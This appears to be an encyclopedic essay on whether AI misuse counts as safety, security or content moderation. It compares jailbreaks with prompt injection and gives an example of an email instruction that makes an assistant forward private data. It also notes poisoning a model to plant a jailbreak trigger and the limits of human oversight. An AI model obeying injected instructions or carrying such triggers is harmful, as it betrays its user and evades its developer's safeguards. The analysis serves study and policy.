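# The dispute over whether AI content misuse is a safety, security or moderation problem

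## What the three words mean and why harmful output fits none of them neatly

AI content misuse means getting an AI system to produce material that its developer's policy forbids, or using such material to harm someone. The material ranges from insults to sexual images of real people and help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. These safeguards sometimes fail, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether to treat that as a failure of AI safety, a breach of AI security, or a problem for content moderators, whose field the industry calls trust and safety.

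A user might get a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, even though the company that runs the chatbot forbids threats. Perhaps the people who trained the model failed to teach it to refuse, the security staff failed to stop someone attacking the product, or the moderators were slow to notice an abusive customer. The company has to decide which team should act. Trainers can change the model, security engineers can close a hole in the product, and moderators can ban the account.

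### Safety in a narrow and a broad sense

Engineers have long used "safety" to mean protection against accidents, and part of the AI field still does. In this narrow sense, AI safety means preventing harm that nobody intended, such as harm from a design flaw or from a system that pursues the wrong objective. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines the term roughly this way. The Axios news report *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* gives the examples of a self-driving car that stops at red lights and a medical tool that identifies a disease correctly. The threatening letter doesn't fit this definition well, because the user wanted the harm.

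In the broad sense, AI safety means preventing any serious harm from AI, including harm that malicious users intend. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) uses this sense in its working definitions, which cover harms that "could be deliberate or accidental" and could affect anything from a single person to a whole nation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise treats safeguards as protection against both misuse and malfunction. Its 2026 edition covers deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. In this sense the letter is a safety matter, but so is nearly everything else that can go wrong with AI. Because the term covers both a missed diagnosis and a bomb recipe, it does not help a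 company decide who should deal with either.

### Trust and safety

Trust and safety is the work of writing rules about what users may post or do, and enforcing them through detection, user reports, removal and account bans. The name comes from online commerce. The auction site eBay used it in a 1999 press release for a programme offering escrow services and customer support. In 2002 the company put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which tried to catch fraud before buyers and sellers exchanged money, as Cryst, Grossman and colleagues recount in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, links the rise of the function to corporate pressures on eBay as it outgrew its start-up stage, and argues that central control displaced an earlier hope that online communities would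 govern themselves. The label has since spread beyond auctions, and TSPA, the field's professional association, describes it in its *Introduction to Trust & Safety* as an umbrella term for the teams at internet companies that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences.

Cryst and colleagues define the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". Their example is someone using a messaging app to threaten the recipient's family. Nobody broke into the app. It delivered the message as designed, and the content of the message caused the harm.

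That comes close to the case of the letter. The journal's priority areas also include several things that people now use AI to make, among them non-consensual intimate images, harassment, fraud and disinformation. Even so, the letter does not fit neatly. On a social platform one user writes and others read, so a reader can report a post and a moderator can remove it. A chatbot session usually has only one user, who got what they asked for, and the company's own product wrote the text. By the time the letter does harm, it is in the neighbour's letterbox or on another firm's website, where the chatbot company's moderators cannot remove it. They can still scan conversations and close accounts, but platform moderation relies most on removal.

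### Two senses of security

"Security" has two meanings in this dispute, and much of the disagreement arises because people switch between them. System security means protecting an AI system, its data and its users from attackers. Public security means protecting a country and its people from crime, attacks and weapons, including those that AI makes easier to carry out or build.

In its 2023 definitions, the UK government used "AI security" in the system sense, to mean protecting models and the systems around them from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Axios reported in February 2025 that experts universally agree on something like this meaning. That month Peter Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee to explain why the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.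 The risks he listed were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are matters of public security, but under the 2023 definitions they would have counted as safety risks.

A problem can be a security problem in one sense of "security" but not the other. A chatbot that gives weapons advice to anyone who asks endangers the public even though nobody has attacked the chatbot. A thief who reads one person's email through a badly built assistant has breached a system without endangering the public. So someone who argues that jailbreaks are a security problem because they could help a terrorist, and concludes that the company's cybersecurity staff should be responsible for them, has switched from one sense to the other. A company makes the reverse switch when it denies that a jailbreak is a security problem because no data leaked. The company may be right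 about the system, but that does not address a government's concern about weapons.

The words "safety" and "security" were ambiguous before chatbots existed. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how people in electricity grids, nuclear power and telecommunications use them, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the three industries. Many languages have one word for both. The scholar Sarah Spiekermann points to German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) gives Chinese *ānquán* as another example. Some readers of an international text on AI safety may therefore take it to be about AI security.

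### What computer security protects, and where a jailbreak falls

Computer security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004), issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave US government agencies a way to rate their systems by how serious the loss of each property would be. Its wording for the first two comes from US law. Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure"; someone who copies a hospital's patient records violates it. Integrity is protection against improper modification or destruction; a clerk who secretly changes a bank balance violates it. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to information or a system, as when attackers knock a website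 offline.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have stopped. Suppose the chatbot refuses to write the letter until the user jailbreaks it. The user is in their own session, on an account they are entitled to use. They don't read anyone else's records, change anything the company stores, or interrupt the service for other customers. The victims of an ordinary breach are the system's owner and the people whose data it holds, but here the person harmed is the neighbour, who may never have used the chatbot.

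One could stretch the old properties to cover this. If a model absorbed dangerous knowledge from its training data, a jailbreak that brings the knowledge out looks something like an unauthorised disclosure. That does not work for the letter, which did not exist until the model wrote it. Integrity is a better candidate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and to produce output that serves the attacker. Read literally, that definition covers every jailbreak. But the danger the catalogue goes on to describe is that attackers exploit the trust that users and businesses place in a system's work, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot has not been fooled by it.

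For generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, Vassilev and colleagues added a fourth attacker goal, "misuse enablement", meaning deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. They reason that the same techniques tend to work across many models and many kinds of misuse, so a catalogue can list the attacks without specifying what each developer forbids. This is tidy for an engineer, but it puts coaxing out an insult under the same heading as coaxing out help with a weapon, and a moderator or a minister would care mostly about the difference between them. The catalogue also leaves out failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

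*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) instead handles the awkwardness by splitting the event into two stages, a failure to protect the system and then the harm to the outside world that follows from it. The 2023 British paper put the breaking of safeguards under a joint heading, "System safety and security". In that paper, the UK government acknowledged that people disagree about several of its key terms.

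### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, a different attack in which text from an attacker, often hidden in a web page or an email, makes a model act against its user's interest. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking.

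Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by what is attacked. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection targets an application that a developer has built on top of a model, and it works because the application joins the developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. The model receives all of it as one stream and cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from anyone else's. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits programs that mix untrusted input into their own commands. By his definition, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

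Willison's example is a personal assistant with access to its owner's email. A stranger sends a message telling the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The owner has asked for nothing improper and is the victim. A filter trained on jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe but let this message through, so a company that confuses jailbreaking with prompt injection can buy the wrong product. Willison also worried that people who dislike safety filters would associate "prompt injection" with censorship and dismiss a problem that could leak their own email.

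Willison also ranked jailbreaking as the less serious problem. He wrote that a jailbreak usually led to nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot, and he did not think he had heard of a real case in which one had helped somebody commit a crime they could not otherwise have committed. That judgement was about the models of March 2024 and needs revisiting as models become more capable. The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection does not depend on it, though Willison concedes that the two can overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the developer's instructions rather than in the model, so an injection can sometimes produce a jailbreak.

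Companies have not settled on Willison's usage. In a December 2024 article for Microsoft, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Ho classes jailbreaks as direct "prompt attacks" and hidden instructions as indirect ones. Ho rates the indirect kind as the greater risk because it can give outsiders access to privileged information. A Microsoft product manager in the same article calls prompt attacks in general a growing security concern, whereas Axios includes attempts to bypass safeguards in a broad view of safety. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* is closer to Willison because it reserves "prompt injection" for cases involving a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

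Government usage has also shifted. In January 2024 Willison objected that NIST's catalogue misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, instead defines a jailbreak as a type of "direct prompting attack", a wider category that covers any attack by the system's main user. Its index still lists "prompt injection" as the only entry under misuse. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software weaknesses, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in its 2026 list. Buyers therefore have to check which attacks the term covers before acting on the ranking.

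### Four examples

Four cases make it possible to compare how different people draw the lines.

- The wrong dose: an ordinary user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. The chatbot gives a dose that is too high, and the user takes it.
- The plain request: a user asks in so many words for a threatening letter to a neighbour, which the developer's policy forbids, and the chatbot writes it.
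- The jailbroken request: the chatbot refuses to write the same letter, and the user gets it by means of a jailbreak.
- The leaked email: an assistant reads an incoming message that contains a hidden instruction, obeys it, and sends its user's private email to a stranger.

The plain request and the jailbroken request produce the same letter, but testers can measure the two separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds AI tests, starts with a harmful prompt in its original form and records whether the answer breaks the rules. It then repeats the test with an adversarial version of the prompt, marking the answer by the same standard, to see whether the system behaves worse. The benchmark also distinguishes a hazard, which is a category of harm such as violent crime, from an attack, which is the method someone uses to bring out the harmful behaviour.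 Both requests for the letter involve the same hazard, but only the jailbroken one involves an attack.

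## How researchers have tried to draw the line

One way to sort the four cases is by whether anyone meant harm. Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University propose this test in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a June 2025 paper. They would reserve "AI safety" for accidents and "AI security" for deliberate attacks, because they think loose use of the terms leads researchers, funders and regulators to choose the wrong remedy.

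Some researchers call an AI system safe if it avoids "causing unintended harmful outcomes" for people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They call it secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and so keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. For them, a security problem involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. The asset might be the model, its training data, the computers it runs on or the functions it performs.

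Lin, Sun and Shroff illustrate the difference between safety and security with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may garble it. To catch this, Alice also sends a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. This doesn't work against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because anyone can calculate a checksum and she can send a new one that matches her altered text. Alice therefore needs a message authentication code. This is also calculated from the message, but with a secret key that only she and Bob hold, so Eve can't produce a valid one.

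The example shows that a defence can work well against accidents and fail completely against a person, even though Bob ends up with the wrong message in both cases. It applies less well to jailbreaks. The key shuts Eve out because she is an outsider, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has a valid account and wants the text that the developer is trying to withhold, and a company cannot issue keys only to customers with good intentions.

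### The four cases under the test of intent

The wrong dose is plainly a safety failure, since neither the user nor the company wanted it. Lin, Sun and Shroff use nearly the same example, a chatbot that gives false medical advice because of gaps in its training.

The leaked email is just as clearly a security failure. The adversary is a stranger, the asset is the email, and the vulnerability is that the assistant obeys instructions in incoming messages. The owner loses confidentiality, one of the properties in the definition.

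The jailbroken request also counts as a security problem. In the paper's leading example of a security failure, which is very similar, an attacker forces a language model past its safety filters and gets it to write malicious code or disinformation. The paper calls this prompt injection, though by Willison's definition it is a jailbreak. Classifying it as a security failure fits the attacker's motive, but it fits the definition of security only if a model's refusals count as part of its integrity, because the text harms other people and not the system. Lin, Sun and Shroff mention in passing that a model's behaviour can be an asset, but don't explain why a refusal should be one.

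The test fails on the plain request. The user wants a letter that will frighten a neighbour, so by intent the case belongs to security. But typing a request that the product grants is not an attack on data, algorithms or operations. The definition of safety doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers "unintended" outcomes without specifying whose intention counts. If the developer's intention counts, the plain request is a safety failure, but so is the jailbroken one, because the developer didn't want that letter written either. If the user's intention counts, the plain request is a security failure even though nothing was attacked.

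The paper's own table of chatbot risks has the same difficulty, since a plain request for malicious code could fall under either safety or security. The table lists "avoiding generation of inherently harmful instructions" under safety, and preventing people from deliberately producing disinformation or malicious code under security.

Lin, Sun and Shroff acknowledge some of this by placing misuse at the intersection of safety and security. This follows partly from how broadly they use the word. They count the false medical advice as misuse too, and a category that includes both honest errors and deliberate attacks is bound to fall in both fields. Their more substantial reason is that failures of one kind lead to the other. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and propagandists can exploit a predictable bias in a model. Even a single piece of software can belong to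 both fields. The paper lists content filters among the tools of safety and the attacks that get past them among the problems of security.

Sorting by intent is also difficult in practice. A novelist who needs a threatening letter for a chapter may type the same words as someone who means to send it. The company sees the words and can only guess at the motive, so it may never find out which kind of failure it has had.

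### Sorting by harm and by what needs protection

Lin, Sun and Shroff build on an earlier framework that puts less weight on motive. Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University and two dozen colleagues set it out in May 2024 in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. In their view, safety work starts from the harm a system may do to the world around it, while security work starts from something that needs protection and an adversary who wants to damage or exploit it.

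These two starting points can both apply to a single event. The plain request involves harm to the neighbour but no attack, which makes it a safety problem. Qi and colleagues accordingly treat training a model to reject requests for disinformation or child abuse material as safety work, even though the people who send such requests mean harm. With the jailbroken request, security specialists would study how the user got past the model's refusals, and safety specialists would study how the letter could harm the neighbour.

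Qi and colleagues supply the step that Lin, Sun and Shroff leave out by treating the guardrail, meaning whatever stops the model from giving harmful answers, as worth protecting for its own sake. Critics who see little danger in jailbreaks point out that when a chatbot is tricked into explaining how to build a bomb, a common demonstration, the explanation is usually naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the attacker has still broken a critical part of the system, and that learning to defend guardrails while the answers are harmless will better prepare researchers for models that know more.

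That is a good reason to study jailbreaks early, but it doesn't help a company decide how urgently to fix any particular one. A guardrail around insults and one around weapons are equally broken when someone gets past them, so the company has to judge urgency by the harm that could result.

Qi and colleagues concede that the framework leaves a grey area between adversarial and ordinary use, since people also feed hostile inputs to AI systems out of curiosity or for fun. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into offensive posts in 2016. Many of those users were probably playing, but their inputs looked much like an attack.

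### What an adversary changes about testing

Once testers have an adversary in mind, they have to measure different things. Accidents tend to follow stable patterns, so an engineer with enough examples can estimate how often each kind of failure happens and work on the common ones. Qi and colleagues point out that developers usually teach models to refuse in the same way, by collecting a large set of forbidden requests and training the model until it seldom complies with them.

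Attackers don't follow stable patterns, because they look for whatever the developer missed. Write L(x) for how bad the model's response to an input x is. An engineer concerned with accidents adjusts the model to lower the average of L(x) over the inputs people are likely to send, while one concerned with attackers adjusts it to lower the maximum of L(x) over all the inputs an attacker could send. A model can do very well on the average and very badly on the maximum. If it grants one forbidden request in a million, it can still look excellent on average, but an attacker who discovers which wording worked can use it every time.

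Security researchers therefore judge defences more harshly. Qi and colleagues write that in security research, a single successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence, but they think applying this standard to safety measures leads people to the wrong conclusion. Experts can get around the refusals of current chatbots, but those refusals still reduce accidental harm. Similarly, research on image recognition has found that a defence attackers had already beaten still helped systems cope with ordinary distortions in pictures.

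A company that wants to know how its model handles both plain requests and deliberate attacks should test for both, as the MLCommons benchmark does. Qi and colleagues complain that early red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, rarely used attacks already known to security researchers. They ask testers to state which adversary they have in mind. Otherwise, readers could mistake a refusal rate measured on plain requests for evidence of how the model would respond to determined criminals.

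Developers can't always improve safety and security together. In adversarial training, an established defence, they train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. This tends to make the model harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a less accurate model may be less safe for people who use it honestly.

Laws can also confuse the two standards. Some developers put a hidden watermark in AI-generated text so that others can recognise it. This works reasonably well when nobody tries to remove the mark, but a determined person can reword the text until the mark is gone, because any marked text has an unmarked version with the same meaning. According to Qi and colleagues, policymakers write rules that suit the ordinary case and expect them to stop deliberate deception too.

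### Misuse as part of safety, and misuse as a category of its own

The *International AI Safety Report* does not separate accidents from attacks. Its interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already included malicious use as a category of risk. The glossary of the January 2025 edition defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and its examples include giving users dangerous information and "being used for nefarious purposes". Lin, Sun and Shroff single out that last phrase as an instance of the broad usage they want to narrow.

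The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), went further in the same direction. It defines a safe system as one that is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which makes misuse one of two named sources of harm rather than one example among several. It also expands the entry on robustness, which in 2025 meant only behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. The entry now includes "withstanding deliberate attempts by malicious users to make the system act harmfully", which makes resistance to jailbreaks part of safe behaviour.

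Both editions define security in the same words, as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or a leak of the model's source code. Lin, Sun and Shroff quote this definition with approval, so the two camps disagree more about whether jailbreaks are a security problem than about what security means. Both camps also assume that safety is a property of an AI system, a premise some researchers reject.

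The report covered fewer kinds of harm even though its definition of safety had widened and gave misuse more prominence. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all covered in the 2025 edition, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, a change that the glossary does not show.

NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists "misuse enablement" separately from attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. The category includes clever prompts as well as attacks that change the model itself. Someone with access to a model's internal settings can retrain it until it stops refusing, and someone who tampers with its training data can plant a secret word that later works as a jailbreak for any request.

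The category covers only people who get around technical restrictions, such as the developer's standing instructions or the model's safety training, so it excludes plain requests. A user who asks for a threatening letter and receives it has broken the developer's written policy but has not got around a technical restriction.

The previous edition of NIST's catalogue apparently drew the boundary elsewhere. Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, described that edition's fourth category as "abuse violations", in which an adversary uses a model's capabilities for malicious ends by creating harmful media or content that supports cyberattacks. On that description, the category depended on what the adversary made and why, so a plain request for harmful content could have qualified. In 2025 NIST replaced it with a category that depends on breaking through a restriction, which is easier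 for an engineer to verify but leaves out people who misuse a model without encountering a restriction.

The catalogue is a work of computer security, but some of the remedies it lists are familiar from content moderation. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that companies log what users do, verify who they are, and ban those whose intentions seem malicious. These measures work against plain requests for harmful content as well as jailbreaks, although the catalogue classifies only the jailbreaks as attacks.

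The table applies the four sets of definitions to the four cases.

| Case | Lin, Sun and Shroff | Qi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Safety | Safety: harm to the user | Safety | Outside the catalogue |
| Plain request | Unclear: bad intent but no attack | Safety: harm to the neighbour | Safety | No category |
| Jailbroken request | Security | Both: a broken guardrail, then harm to the neighbour | Safety, through robustness | Misuse enablement |
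| Leaked email | Security | Both: a subverted assistant, then harm to its owner | Safety and security | Privacy compromise |

### One word or two

People who want a single broad term can argue that a neighbour harmed by an AI-written letter suffers the same harm however the user got the AI to write it. A government that wants to know how dangerous AI is needs to count all such harm, whatever the method. Even Lin, Sun and Shroff accept that a broad use of "AI safety" can help in public debate and high-level policy.

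Defining safety and security separately can also leave gaps between them. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded defences against adversarial attacks on AI. A study of why chatbots write threats when simply asked to would not have clearly fit either programme, because it involves a malicious user but no attack on the model.

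When everyone assumes that a broad term covers something, no one may end up responsible for it. Qi and colleagues imagine academics calling for "AI safety" regulation on the assumption that it includes security, and officials who treat the two as separate then writing rules that cover only accidents. Something similar happened with medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the matter in 2022.

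Qi and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. They searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. The count shows which word Meta preferred but not how much work it did on attacks, because a company can test for jailbreaks and call that safety.

The case for keeping "safety" and "security" as separate terms is mainly that the two kinds of work use different methods. A team that thinks only about accidents may never try a serious attack, while one that thinks only about attackers may reject a simple filter because an expert can beat it, even though it would have stopped most plain requests. With separate names, each kind of work can have its own specialists, tests and budget.

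Diplomats have had their own reasons to distinguish "safety" from "security". When the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries, it could share safety techniques more readily than security techniques, because explaining how it guarded its own facilities might have exposed their weaknesses. Negotiators had to be clear about which they were offering, especially in languages such as Russian and Chinese, which use one word for both.

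The distinction may matter in court too. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that an American court could hold a company liable if it installed no guardrails and its model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through anyway, the court might decide that the user, not the company, caused the harm. The company might then be liable for the plain request but not for the jailbroken one, even though the neighbour received the same letter in both cases. The law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreed standard for how well a chatbot should resist attack.

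These are good reasons to record whether an attack took place, but it doesn't follow that the two kinds of case need different names. A tester can describe the adversary, and a court can ask what precautions the company took, while both call the whole subject safety. Qi and colleagues themselves ask only that people who manage AI risk pursue both aims, whatever definitions they use. The nuclear precedent is also less clear-cut than it looks, because by 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency was suggesting that the safety and security communities would benefit from working together more, after decades of separate rules and treaties.

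## The British and American institutes drop the word safety

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute to test and study powerful models, and in 2025 both removed "safety" from the name. The British government replaced it with "security" and the American government with "standards and innovation".

### The British announcement of February 2025

Peter Kyle announced the British change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, the British government gave national security and "global governance" as its reasons.

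The UK government explained the change in a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers wanted the name to reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. These were the same risks that Kyle later listed for MPs: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers also expected the new name to raise public confidence in AI, so that more businesses would adopt it and the economy would grow.

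The most concrete change was a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes that AI makes easier. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, and the government was preparing to criminalise tools built for that purpose. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

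The government wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle promised in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". These statements are consistent only if the institute had never paid much attention to bias.

Kyle made much the same argument when he reported to Parliament ten days later. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In his letter to the Commons committee that day, he named two programmes that would deal with bias instead. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and his department's work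 on assurance covers checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

He also told the committee that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. In the written statement, Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously but said Britain had to examine every model regardless of origin. This instruction probably affected what the institute worked on more directly than the new name did.

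Both documents still include one risk that the word "security" hardly suggests. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. A model that acts against the wishes of everyone in charge of it, without any attacker involved, is a safety problem in the narrow sense. It can also count as a public security problem if "security" means protecting the country from grave danger from any cause, but that definition makes the word nearly as broad as "safety".

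### What the institute studied before and after

The government's 2023 paper introducing the institute gave it four areas to evaluate: capabilities that malicious people could exploit, effects on society (including biased outputs and discrimination), the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of human control. Kyle was therefore right that weapons and cyberattacks had been priorities from the beginning, but bias had been part of the plan too, although the institute may have done little about it before 2025.

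The 2023 paper used "AI security" to mean the security of AI systems. Under that definition, an AI Security Institute would protect models from theft and tampering. Kyle plainly meant public security, and the institute's work has remained much wider than the paper's definition allows.

The AI Security Institute says advanced AI should be "safe, secure and beneficial". Its staff evaluate risks to national security and public safety, and they work on safeguards, alignment and control. Alignment means trying to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and control means limiting the damage the model could do if alignment fails. Someone who knew only the institute's new name would probably not expect it to work on alignment or control.

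The institute's staff compared how well open and closed models perform at cyber tasks. They found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This matters for misuse because a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. The study also fits Kyle's instruction to test open models from anywhere. But cybercrime was already in the 2023 plan, so the institute could have published the same result if it were still called the Safety Institute.

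Persuasion fits the word "security" less well. The institute ran large experiments, published in *Science*, on what makes conversational AI persuasive. If a hostile state uses such a chatbot to influence an election, that is a matter of public security. If a shop uses it to sell sofas, it isn't, though the shop may rely on the same techniques. The 2023 plan placed persuasion partly under effects on society, along with bias. The word "security" alone can't explain why the institute kept persuasion and dropped bias when it was renamed, but Kyle's explicit instruction about bias can.

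The institute would do much the same work on safeguards under either name. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before their release. The 2023 paper already covered the breaking of safeguards, so testers could look for jailbreaks under the old name.

The institute's most prominent advice of 2026 was about human oversight of AI, which can fail without a terrorist or fraudster being involved. Its directors gave this advice in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November (listed by the institute as de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).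 In the passages Byrne reproduces, the directors warn that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

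The 2025 announcement removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's stated subjects and added a criminal misuse team and closer ties with defence. The growth of the institute's cyber and oversight work is much harder to attribute to the new name. Kyle pointed to a clear upward trend, over the previous 18 months, in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Models kept improving after that, and the institute would have had to test them under its old name too.

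Funding is no better as evidence, because recent cyberattacks would have given the government a reason to spend whatever the institute was called. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government said that the Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review for purposes including testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers were then dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that they suspected AI had enabled. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined.

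### Bias and other social harms

The main objection to the security frame is that it excludes harms such as discrimination. If a company uses a chatbot to sort job applications and it ranks women below equally qualified men, nobody has attacked the chatbot, and the country is in no danger from terrorists or criminals. The case therefore falls outside both senses of security, though it can count as a serious harm to many people in the broad sense of safety. In its February 2025 report on the British and American changes, Axios raised the concern that a narrow approach could leave out bias in decisions made by AI.

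Infosecurity Magazine drew the same conclusion under the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security". It reported that the institute would no longer focus on ethical issues and would dedicate itself to countering cyber threats. The first claim is a fair reading of the press release, but the second is too narrow because the government had also listed chemical weapons and abuse images.

Kyle replied that other parts of his department would handle bias. But the institute's officials are the best placed to detect discrimination in a new model before its release, because they have priority access to leading models, large computing resources and a technical staff of over 100. Kyle told them not to focus on bias, and he did not tell the committee that the fairness programme would get comparable access or resources.

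His position has some merit. People disagree about what counts as bias, often along party lines, and a technical body that tried to settle the matter could lose the trust it needs to study weapons. Experts in discrimination may also do better work elsewhere. But these are arguments for dividing the work, and they hold only if someone else actually takes on bias.

Chris Sestito, who founded the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that anyone could cleanly sort AI problems into bias and content, and told Axios that "we can't be flippant" about doing so. He also feared that the public would come to see AI safety as censorship, as had happened with moderation on social platforms, even though it includes work such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models. If he was right about the public, the word "security" may have protected some of the work by making it harder to dismiss. Dane Sherrets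 of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, noted that British efforts to stop AI from generating child abuse material appeared to be continuing. Platform moderators have long dealt with such material, and the government moved this work under "security" without apparent difficulty.

Keeping the word "safety" would not have guaranteed that the institutes worked on bias. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from the 2026 edition of a report that still has "safety" in its title. But the British institute's new name makes the omission easier to defend, because an official can reply that discrimination isn't a security matter.

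Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, was worried instead about the partnership with the defence laboratory. She pointed out that attackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and extract sensitive data used to train them. She warned that officials might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security, and so approve military uses before the systems were ready. Kyle was talking about public security, whereas much of Khlaaf's argument concerns system security. She feared that the government would neglect system security while claiming to serve public security.

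Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release announced both the new name and an agreement with Anthropic, which gives her concern some support. However, a separate government unit made that agreement, which dealt mainly with public services and scientific research. The institute's own dependence on companies is a more serious problem, and it became the main issue in the dispute in 2026.

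### Whether the institute is fit for purpose

In October 2026, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. By then people were arguing less about which risks it studied than about what it could do when a company disagreed with it.

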